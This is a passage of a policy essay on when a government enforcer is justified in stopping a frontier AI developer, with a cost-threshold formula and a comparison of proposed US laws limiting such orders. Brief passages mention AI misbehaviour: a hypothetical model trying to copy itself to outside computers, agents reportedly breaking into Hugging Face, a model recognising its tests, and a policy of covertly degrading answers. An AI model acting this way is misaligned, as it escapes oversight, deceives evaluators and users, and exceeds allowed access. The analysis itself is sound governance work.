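
### A rule for when to act

A simple rule can weigh the two mistakes against each other. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the developer would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it.
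- L is the loss from that catastrophe.
- e is the share of the loss that stopping the developer would prevent.
- F is the cost of a false positive.
- A is the expected cost of abuse, meaning the harm the enforcer might do with its power multiplied by the chance that it does it.

If the enforcer leaves the developer alone, the expected loss is p·L. If it steps in, the expected loss from the catastrophe falls by p·e·L, but society risks paying F for nothing and has to bear A in any case. The enforcer should therefore act when

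p·e·L > (1 − p)·F + A.

Solving for p gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

p* = (F + A) / (e·L + F).

Nobody knows the true values, so any numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a false positive (L = 1000 and F = 10) and stopping the developer prevents half the loss (e = 0.5). If there is no danger of abuse (A = 0), the threshold is 10/510, or about 2%. The threshold rises to 9.8% if A is 40, which could stand for a 4% chance of a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, and to 21.6% if A is 100.

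With these numbers, abuse matters more than false positives. Starting from A = 40, doubling F raises the threshold only from 9.8% to 11.5%, while doubling A raises it to 17.6%. People who want an enforcer to act early, on weak evidence, therefore have a strong reason to make its power hard to abuse. If A reached 500, equal to the most harm the enforcer could prevent, it should not act even against a developer that was certain to cause a catastrophe.

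F also depends on how the developer is stopped. Delaying a product by a month may do little harm, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a far more harmful false positive. If F were 200 and A were 40, the threshold would be about 34%.

### Most alarms are false

The enforcer also has to estimate p. As in the earlier example of capability tests, most alarms are false when few projects are dangerous, and a biased enforcer makes this worse. Suppose 2 projects out of 100 would cause a catastrophe and the test is as accurate as before, catching 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flagging 10% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous projects and 9.8 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is

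1.8 / (1.8 + 9.8) ≈ 15.5%.

Now suppose the enforcer is biased against certain companies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless projects. It still catches 1.8 dangerous ones, but it also flags 29.4 harmless ones, and the chance falls to

1.8 / (1.8 + 29.4) ≈ 5.8%.

| Expected cost of abuse (A) | Threshold | Fair enforcer (15.5%) | Biased enforcer (5.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | may act | may act |
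| 40 | 9.8% | may act | may not act |
| 100 | 21.6% | may not act | may not act |

When A is 40, the fair enforcer is permitted to stop the projects it flags and the biased one is not, although both catch the same number of dangerous projects. Using the same A for both favors the biased enforcer, because an enforcer that flags companies it dislikes is also more likely to abuse its power in other ways and should have a higher A.

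In the first row, where nobody fears that the enforcer will abuse its power, the calculation could justify stopping all 100 projects without testing them. Each project has a 2% chance of being dangerous before any test, which is just above the exact threshold of 1.96%. Anyone who leaves abuse out of the calculation can therefore easily end up recommending a ban on all projects.

A second test would help a great deal. If the fair enforcer retested its flagged projects with an equally accurate and independent test, about 62% of the projects that failed both would be dangerous, enough to justify action even with A at 100. But the enforcer would miss 19% of dangerous projects instead of 10%. These figures also depend on the two tests making mistakes for different reasons, and a model that can recognise one test may well recognise the other.

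### Precaution and its critics

Many people would object to waiting for a threshold when the possible harm is so great. The best-known expression of this view is the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever wants to go ahead to prove that the activity is safe, which no frontier developer could do today.

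The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because they lead "in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. An agency enforcing preventive containment can't prove that it will never become a tyrant, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid both the reckless project and the agency meant to stop it.

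The rule avoids this paralysis by comparing the risks, but it needs a value for p. Sunstein discusses unknown probabilities in *‘We simply do not know’*. One possible answer is maximin, or choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. In the first you receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly more sensible.

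Gardiner borrows John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is intolerable, and the chooser cares little about the gains given up. AI arguably meets the first two, but Sunstein points out that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He adds that earlier writers used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

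Maximin is even less helpful if the protective measure might lead to permanent tyranny, because then both options have a terrible worst case. Break-even analysis, also discussed in Sunstein's article, is more useful and can work when experts agree only on a range of probabilities. With a threshold of 9.8%, the enforcer should act if experts put the probability of danger between 12% and 40%, and hold off if they put it between 1% and 5%. If they can narrow it only to between 1% and 50%, the rule doesn't determine whether to act, and better information would be very valuable.

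### No second try

The best argument for precaution is that humanity cannot correct a mistake that causes its extinction. Societies usually regulate by trial and error, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that innovation should go ahead unless it demonstrably causes harm, with legal restrictions coming afterwards. This is sensible for most products, because a legislature that acts too late can still compensate the victims and protect everyone else. It can do neither if the first demonstrated harm kills everyone.

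*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the legal argument that a threat to humanity's existence could, in theory, require precautionary regulation even though scientists still disagree about it. It criticizes opponents of regulation for using scientific uncertainty to ignore the danger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in a complex system, the costs of delay can multiply, as they do in a pandemic, while the costs of acting early often only add up.

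That argument is convincing for its example of requiring extra safeguards after a worrying test result, but less convincing for stopping a developer. A company that has been stopped falls further behind the leader every month, so the harm from early intervention can compound too.

Some people treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that any chance of it, however small, would justify stopping any developer. The same reasoning applied to a permanent tyranny would rule out creating an enforcer, however likely it was to prevent extinction. The two arguments cancel out, so neither helps much in deciding what to do.

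It makes more sense to compare the chances of the two disasters, AI catastrophe and lasting tyranny. Suppose they are equally bad and stopping a harmless developer does little harm by comparison. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the enforcer does nothing, and e the fraction of that risk that acting would remove. The enforcer should then act only if p·e is greater than the chance that acting leads to lasting tyranny. If p is 10% and e is 0.5, the chance of tyranny has to be below 5%. Someone who considers tyranny only half as bad as catastrophe, perhaps because even a well-protected ruler might one day fall, could accept up to 10%. This comparison is still too simple, since a ruler without rivals might build AI carelessly and cause the catastrophe anyway.

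### A pause or a permanent stop

A short pause usually prevents less than a permanent stop, but it does less harm and gives the enforcer less power. Suppose a pause has e = 0.2, F = 2 and A = 10, while a permanent stop has e = 0.8, F = 50 and A = 100. With L still at 1000, the threshold is about 6% for the pause and 18% for the permanent stop. An enforcer could therefore justify a pause on evidence far too weak for a permanent stop, provided the pause ends. Officials who expect to keep renewing it should use the higher threshold.

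The US government has already imposed short stops. It restricted Anthropic's models, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Even if both decisions were mistakes, the companies could recover from them.

How much a pause achieves depends on what developers do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that would need 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe along the way from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the original pace. Its computing power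 quadruples every year, so after a year's delay the same development needs an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety research.

In the version of this policy that Gan highlights, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. That trade is well worth making if the 75% figure is right, though it could harm people who need a new drug during those two years.

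The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a company that did only safety research would take 2.9 months to halve the danger, and would have to halve it almost six times to meet the proposed limit on risk. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not meet that limit without delaying its models by more than a year. A pause by itself also does nothing about models that already exist. Gan leaves rival developers out of the calculation, except as a reason for the limit on delay.

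Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues more generally for temporary restraint. People learn about a technology both by building it and by waiting, but they can't undo what they have built. Slowing down now preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives. The paper favours a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn, because it works well whatever the companies know or want.

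Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful models have caused no significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about what a pause would have sacrificed. But it doesn't show that the people who wanted one were wrong at the time, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm it guards against never happens.

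### Who pays for a false positive

The harm from wrongly stopping a developer (F) includes more than the developer's lost profits. Suppose the project would have led to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If another company finds the same treatment six months later than the project would have, about 50,000 people die who could have been saved. If the enforcer has already stopped the other companies, the delay may be longer and many more people may die. F is therefore likely to rise with every developer the enforcer stops, so an estimate that was right for the first may be much too low for the fifth.

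The benefits and dangers of AI may also fall on different people. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can veto AI development by accepting a permanent cut in its consumption. A sufficiently risk-averse household uses the veto because it can't fully insure itself against being one of the losers, even when the owners of AI would gain enough to compensate everyone who lost. This choice is rational, but a government could perhaps satisfy such households more cheaply by sharing the gains than by stopping developers.

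### What happens after the first stop

The rule considers one decision at a time, but an enforcer makes many. In the earlier example, the fair enforcer would stop about 12 projects out of 100. If each stop carried a separate 4% chance of leading to lasting tyranny, the chance after 12 stops would be

1 − (0.96)¹² ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

Every one of those stops could pass the test, yet few people would knowingly accept the total.

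The true figure might be lower, because the chances are not independent. Most of the danger may come from creating the enforcer, in which case the twelfth stop adds little. But an official deciding on the twelfth stop would then disregard that danger because it already exists. Legislators therefore have to consider the full risk of abuse when they create the enforcer, since nobody is likely to consider it later.

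Developers would also react to the rule. A company that knows the threshold may improve its precautions to stay below it, in which case the enforcer prevents harm without stopping anyone. Others may learn to hide the warning signs. If the test caught only half of the dangerous projects instead of 90%, the chance that a flagged project was dangerous would fall from 15.5% to about 9.3%, and the fair enforcer could no longer act with A at 40. It also could not act if developers moved abroad so easily that stopping them prevented only a quarter of the loss, because the threshold would rise to about 19%.

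### The employees' letter

An enforcer might make fewer mistakes if good tools were ready before a crisis. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to start preparing such tools in a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures a few days later. Nolan lists Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki among the signatories, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

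The open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that companies could be close to automating AI research and that AI might then become too capable for anyone to understand or control. Society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signers don't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

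The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. The signers have seen more of the technology than almost anyone else, but they work for companies that a shared slowdown could protect from competition.

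Under the rule, preparing tools is attractive because little is lost if the danger turns out to be small. Good tools could also make a later stop more precise, which would raise e and lower F. But they might also raise A, since a government could use them against its critics.

### Preparing without regret

The most thorough assessment of the letter comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which divides the argument into three claims. It finds good evidence for the first, that companies are moving quickly towards automating AI research, but is less sure how much this would speed up progress. The other two claims are harder to measure: that automation would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. The Institute thinks these call for preparation rather than a commitment to slow down. The first claim looks stronger now, because the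 Institute assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, while METR's November estimate is about half that time.

The Institute proposes an "if-then" approach. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, to society's defences, or to getting existing AI to more users. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A mistaken intervention would do the developer relatively little harm, because it would keep its customers and most of its business.

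The Institute also makes 23 recommendations for the near term and sets five criteria for them. The measures should be cheap or useful even if the danger proves small, for instance, and should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. In a companion essay, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute admit they aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, since governments may regulate badly. But they fear that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

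Some of the recommendations clearly fit the low-regret criteria. The Institute wants at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, and more research on how to verify what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets, a field in which barely 50 people work. Tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese developers are harder to call low-regret. They might buy time, but they could also make China less willing to join the international effort the letter asks for.

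### Making a miss less costly

The great advantage of building up society's defences over stopping developers is that nobody has to work out who is dangerous. Defences also protect people from the threats an enforcer misses. If better defences halved the loss from a catastrophe, from 1000 to 500, the threshold with A at 40 would rise from 9.8% to about 19%. The fair enforcer would then have to leave its flagged projects alone unless it had better evidence than a single test.

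The Institute for Progress makes the same point without giving numbers. It argues that Anthropic's Mythos model need not have led to government restrictions if companies and public services could find and repair software flaws quickly. Restrictions on American models help only for a limited time anyway, because Chinese and open-weight models have tended to follow about eight months behind.

Biological weapons are harder to defend against. The Institute recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders, and that the government spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early. Both measures would be worth having even if no AI ever helped anyone make a weapon, but they wouldn't do much against an AI that had escaped human control and could plan around them.

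A company that expects to be held liable for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, even if no official ever looks at its models. Herbosch (2026), writing about liability and discrimination law, rejects both sweeping ethical rules and a moratorium on regulation, and prefers narrow duties such as thorough documentation and clear accountability. Good records would also help an enforcer avoid false positives, because a careful developer could show what it had done. But liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for only 1% of it, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction.

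In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons in which public and philanthropic money would give independent scientists enough computing power to work near the frontier. Konwinski takes the dangers of AI seriously but thinks a few private companies already decide too much. One example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed it after researchers complained.

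A commons would be expensive and carry some risk. Training one frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. If it did reach the frontier, it would be another project that could go wrong, and it would have to decide which results were too dangerous to publish. It could be most useful as a source of experts who work for neither the enforcer nor the developers. They could run the second test on a project that an enforcer wanted to stop, and tell the public if the enforcer kept flagging harmless projects.

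## What legal safeguards could restrain a national authority?

Independent experts could tell the public that an enforcer was blocking harmless projects, but they couldn't make it stop. Someone would need the legal power to cancel its orders. Three American proposals from 2026 would let the government stop dangerous AI, and they differ most in how hard it would be for the government to do so.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, would let a government agency block the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that makes the other three worse.

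The main rival in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

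In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill has similar harm thresholds but would require the government to persuade a court before it could block anything.

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
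|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Deployment | Training, deployment and internal use | Release or use |
| Who would give the order | An agency, or a court at its request | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| Who could evaluate | Qualified outsiders, perhaps with a licence | Licensed outsiders, for the largest developers | Outsiders who register and certify themselves |

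The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Lawmakers who draft its successors will have to settle the same questions.

### A standard published in advance

The Cato Institute pointed out that the government gave no public explanation when it imposed export controls on Fable 5. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that, on paper, the administration's policy and its officials' statements had suggested Anthropic could release the model without asking permission. If the government had published a standard, Anthropic could have tested the model against it before release, and a judge could have checked the result. A published standard would also have made it harder for an official to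 pick a target first and find a reason afterwards.

A standard causes almost no delay in an emergency, because officials write it beforehand, but a vague one can still fail to restrain them. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a clever official could reach either conclusion about almost any frontier model. The bill also gives the Secretary an odd incentive not to publish methods for judging a danger. If the Secretary has published them, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding that a long-term order requires. Otherwise, the Secretary can skip the assessment.

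A standard can also go out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computation and spending thresholds but never lower them, even though better algorithms keep making dangerous models cheaper to train. Anthropic's draft is more rigid. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules, and it may take years to act.

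### The same rule for the government's friends

A well-written standard offers little protection if officials apply it only to companies they dislike. Anthropic's framework would therefore hold all equally capable models to the same standard and forbid officials from favouring or penalising a developer for unrelated reasons. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, though a judge might find unexplained favouritism arbitrary.

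The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a federal laboratory might continue training the kind of model that the Secretary had just forbidden a company to train. Even without this exemption, a president's own appointee would probably not halt a project the president wanted. But Congress could at least require the laboratory to run the same tests as companies and send the results to committees that include opposition members.

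An agency would be far too slow if it had to test every comparable model before it could stop one. It could instead stop the model first and then have 30 days to test the rivals and publish the results. Officials could still argue that no two models are equivalent, but they would have to do so with the scores public.

### Who evaluates the evaluators?

Independent evaluators guard against officials who invent dangers and companies that hide real ones. The two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now give some evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.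 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators see far more than outsiders used to. But the companies chose them and let them in voluntarily, and without a law requiring access, the companies could withdraw it. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Since METR works at both companies, pressure on one small organisation could weaken the checks on both.

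The right to redact matters most when the evidence is most alarming, because the same paragraph may describe both a dangerous technique and an embarrassing one. In an earlier report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by having the evaluator send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could redact only the public copy. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it. This would protect the public from a secretive company, but the department could still leave a redaction in place because it hid the government's own mistake.

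Much of the anger over Anthropic's draft was about the licensing of evaluators. The draft would let companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results, and let evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Anthropic had warned of the same danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", in its June framework, and had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence, but developers would still choose which one to use.

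It would also leave some developers without a licensed evaluator, because only companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one. A lab with no product could spend any amount and never need one. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap because it covers developers with either high revenue or high spending.

### What happened at Boeing

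Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under its oversight, American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX. For decades, it had let Boeing employees certify some of the company's own work, and by 2018 they were certifying 96% of it, an agency official told *The New York Times*. The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, another crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European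 Union had done so.

A House committee's 2020 investigation found that 39% of the Boeing employees who answered an internal survey about this work had perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. So the FAA failed to stop a dangerous product partly because it relied on the manufacturer's staff for information. The AI evaluators are outsiders, but a government with few experts of its own would depend on them just as heavily.

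### What the government has to prove

If the government has to prove its case in court, an official can't stop a developer on a hunch or out of spite. Anthropic's draft would require the court to decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Hashim's readers that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

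Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the power is never used. The principle is reasonable, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened is very hard to prove. In an earlier example, an enforcer was right to act once the chance of catastrophe passed about 10%. A judge who required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse every order where the chance was between 10% and 50%.

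One solution is to require firm proof of the facts but not of the predicted harm. The government might have to prove that a model gave testers a workable recipe for a virus, or that the company had switched off its monitoring, but not that somebody was going to release the virus. Congress would decide beforehand which facts were serious enough to justify a stop.

The FRONTIER Act would require less of the government. The Secretary would have to present "adequate evidence" at a hearing inside the Commerce Department. If the case then went to court, the developer would have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is difficult when judges know less about AI than officials do.

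### A judge before the stop or soon after it

American safety law handles emergencies in two ways. If a factory poses an imminent danger, the Labor Department must ask a federal judge to intervene, though the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without hearing from the owner. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out at once, and the operator can appeal afterwards to an independent commission.

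Cimino compared Anthropic's draft to workplace safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that ordinary workplace accidents don't threaten permanent loss of control over the future. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue later, as it did with Fable 5, but under a formal procedure that the company can quickly challenge in court. He takes seriously the risk that the government would abuse this power, especially by using it as a threat, but thinks Anthropic has put its business interests first. Hashim is a little kinder, and sees the draft as an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Both explanations may be true. A company in Anthropic's position has unusual experience of needing protection from the government, but it is badly placed to judge how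 much is too much.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model before a court reviewed the order, but the company would have to wait too long to challenge it. A provisional order could last 45 days, and no court could normally review it until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let it expire without issuing a final order, it appears that no court could ever rule on it. The bill's exception for constitutional claims seems to cover challenges to the law itself, not a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech. That kind of claim helped Anthropic win in California, where Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 27 days after Hegseth announced them.

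At the pace METR measured, a developer frozen for 45 days would fall behind by a factor of about 1.3 in the length of task its models can do. If a final order extended the freeze by another 90 days, the gap would grow to a factor of about 2.3.

### What the surveillance court's numbers show

Requiring a judge's approval before the stop may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists, rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications from 1979 to 2012, or about 0.03%.

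The court's high approval rate doesn't prove that it is a rubber stamp, as critics say, because officials may withdraw or rewrite a weak application before the court formally rejects it. In 2013, the presiding judge told the Senate that 24.4% of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court asked questions or took other action. The federal courts now publish fuller figures, which show that in 2017 the court denied 26 of 1,614 applications outright, denied 50 in part and modified 391, or 29% in total. Judges in ordinary criminal cases also approve nearly all wiretap applications.

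A better reason for doubt is that the court usually hears only from the government. It approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and the judges had little chance of noticing what the FBI had left out.

A judge has to consider a wiretap request without hearing from the target, because the tap would be useless if the target knew about it. A developer ordered to stop work can argue its side, since it learns of the order as soon as it has to comply. It may therefore be better protected by a judge who hears both sides five days after the stop than by one who hears only the government the day before.

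### Orders that run out

An order without an end date can last because nobody bothers to lift it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. That would make officials reconsider the order, but they could renew it any number of times. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have kept it in force for more than 45 years.

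The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 2001 attacks. The president could use emergency powers for a week or two without legislative approval. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two months, but the next two-month extension would require 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule, requiring a majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for later ones.

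Under Ackerman's rule, a governing party with 55% of the seats could extend an emergency once and would then need help from its opponents. This protects well against a government that wants to make its powers permanent, but it works less well if the danger is real and lasting. After about six months, 88 of the 435 members of the House could end the emergency, and a rich AI company might win over that many. Ackerman would answer that emergency powers exist to give a legislature time to pass ordinary laws, and that six months is a fair amount of time if Congress uses it.

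Congress would do better to vote on the emergency power as a whole than on a particular company. The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named person or company by statute, and a vote to keep one developer closed might come too close to that.

### Paying for mistakes

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework would compensate a developer that was wrongly ordered to stop. If the agency had to pay compensation, harassing a critic would be more expensive and officials would have a reason to check their evidence, but they might also hesitate over an order they ought to sign at once. Paying from the Treasury instead of the agency's budget would make officials less hesitant, but also somewhat less careful.

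Wrongful stops are also hard to identify. The test could be whether the evidence supported the order when it was issued. Congress might cover some costs of justified orders too. The Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry that it orders them to destroy during bird flu outbreaks, partly so that they will report sick birds early. Similarly, a developer that reported its own alarming test result could recover the cost of its idle chips, while one that had hidden the result would get nothing. But compensation is a poor substitute for a quick hearing, because money can't restore a lead that a developer lost during the stop.

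### Investigators who don't judge their own cases

An official who has publicly called a company dangerous will be reluctant to admit a mistake a month later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would issue the order, could choose the hearing officer, and would decide whether to uphold it. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would have appointed that official and wouldn't need their agreement.

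Aviation has a better arrangement. When the FAA suspends a pilot's licence in an emergency, the pilot has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to lift the immediate suspension. The pilot stays grounded while the board considers the request, which it must answer within five days. It must decide the whole appeal within 60.

Formal separation may not last. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, and the Supreme Court has since let him remove members of several other supposedly independent agencies while they challenged their dismissal. A president can't dismiss a federal judge, so a judge would be a safer choice for the first review of an order against a powerful company. The judge would need technical advisers from outside the Commerce Department, or the investigators would end up deciding the case anyway.

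### Other ways to stop a developer

Officials can avoid all these safeguards if they can stop the developer under a different law. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. This is one of the bill's best features, though an official could try to get around it by giving a different reason, such as espionage. Anthropic's draft, as Cimino describes it, has no comparable protection. It would protect Anthropic from the new power but leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so officials could still issue the kind of order that took Fable 5 offline.

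State governments can act if the federal government is careless or captured, but both bills would override much of the state law on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the FRONTIER Act targets. Anthropic's draft would go further and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

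Anthropic has retreated on this clause. Cimino said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei conceded that the clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the document as a seemingly complete bill. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### One order to halt a training run

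Suppose a large developer is a month into a training run that costs $100 million a month, and the Secretary of Commerce orders it to stop. Of the three proposals, only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers training, so the order follows its timetable.

In one version of the story, the order is urgent because a licensed evaluator discovers that the unfinished model has been trying to copy itself to outside computers. The evaluator has up to 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who can skip the usual notice and sign a provisional order the same day. The developer then saves a copy of the half-trained model and stops the run. The law delays this by at most three days, and by less if the evaluator reports sooner. A longer delay is likely before the discovery, while nobody has noticed what the model is doing. If the Commerce Department instead had to prepare a detailed case and convince a judge first, as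 in Anthropic's draft, the run could continue for days or weeks after the discovery.

In the other version, the evaluator has found nothing unusual, but the developer's founder has been attacking the president on television. The Secretary signs the order anyway, citing the general unpredictability of AI. The FRONTIER Act doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't require an evaluator's finding. Congress receives the order and its preliminary basis within three days, and an opposition member may ask why the evaluator is not mentioned. The developer requests a hearing on the first day and gets to see the evidence, but the Secretary can take until day 31 to reject its arguments and then has a week to issue a final order. The developer can sue only after that, and the judge has ten days to set a timetable. By then it is day 48, and the stop has cost about $160 million. If the Secretary lets the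 order lapse on day 38 instead, the developer has lost more than five weeks and may never get a ruling.

A judge could also be required to hear both sides within five days, while the run stays stopped. The urgent order would not be delayed, and the evaluator's records would probably be enough to uphold it. The abusive order would probably be struck down, because the government could not name a published test that the model failed. The developer could then resume from its saved copy, having lost about $17 million, which the government could refund.

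A more careful Secretary would be harder to catch. Suppose the order cited a real weakness, confirmed by the evaluator, that every other leading model shared. The judge would probably uphold the order on day five. The abuse would come to light only around day 30, when the agency had to publish its tests of the rival models, and only if the law required such tests, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

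## Could an international body be trusted with the power?

A federal judge can free an American developer from an unjustified order, but no American court can stop a reckless project abroad. Only an international enforcer could reach developers everywhere, but its victims would have nobody to appeal to if it abused its power.

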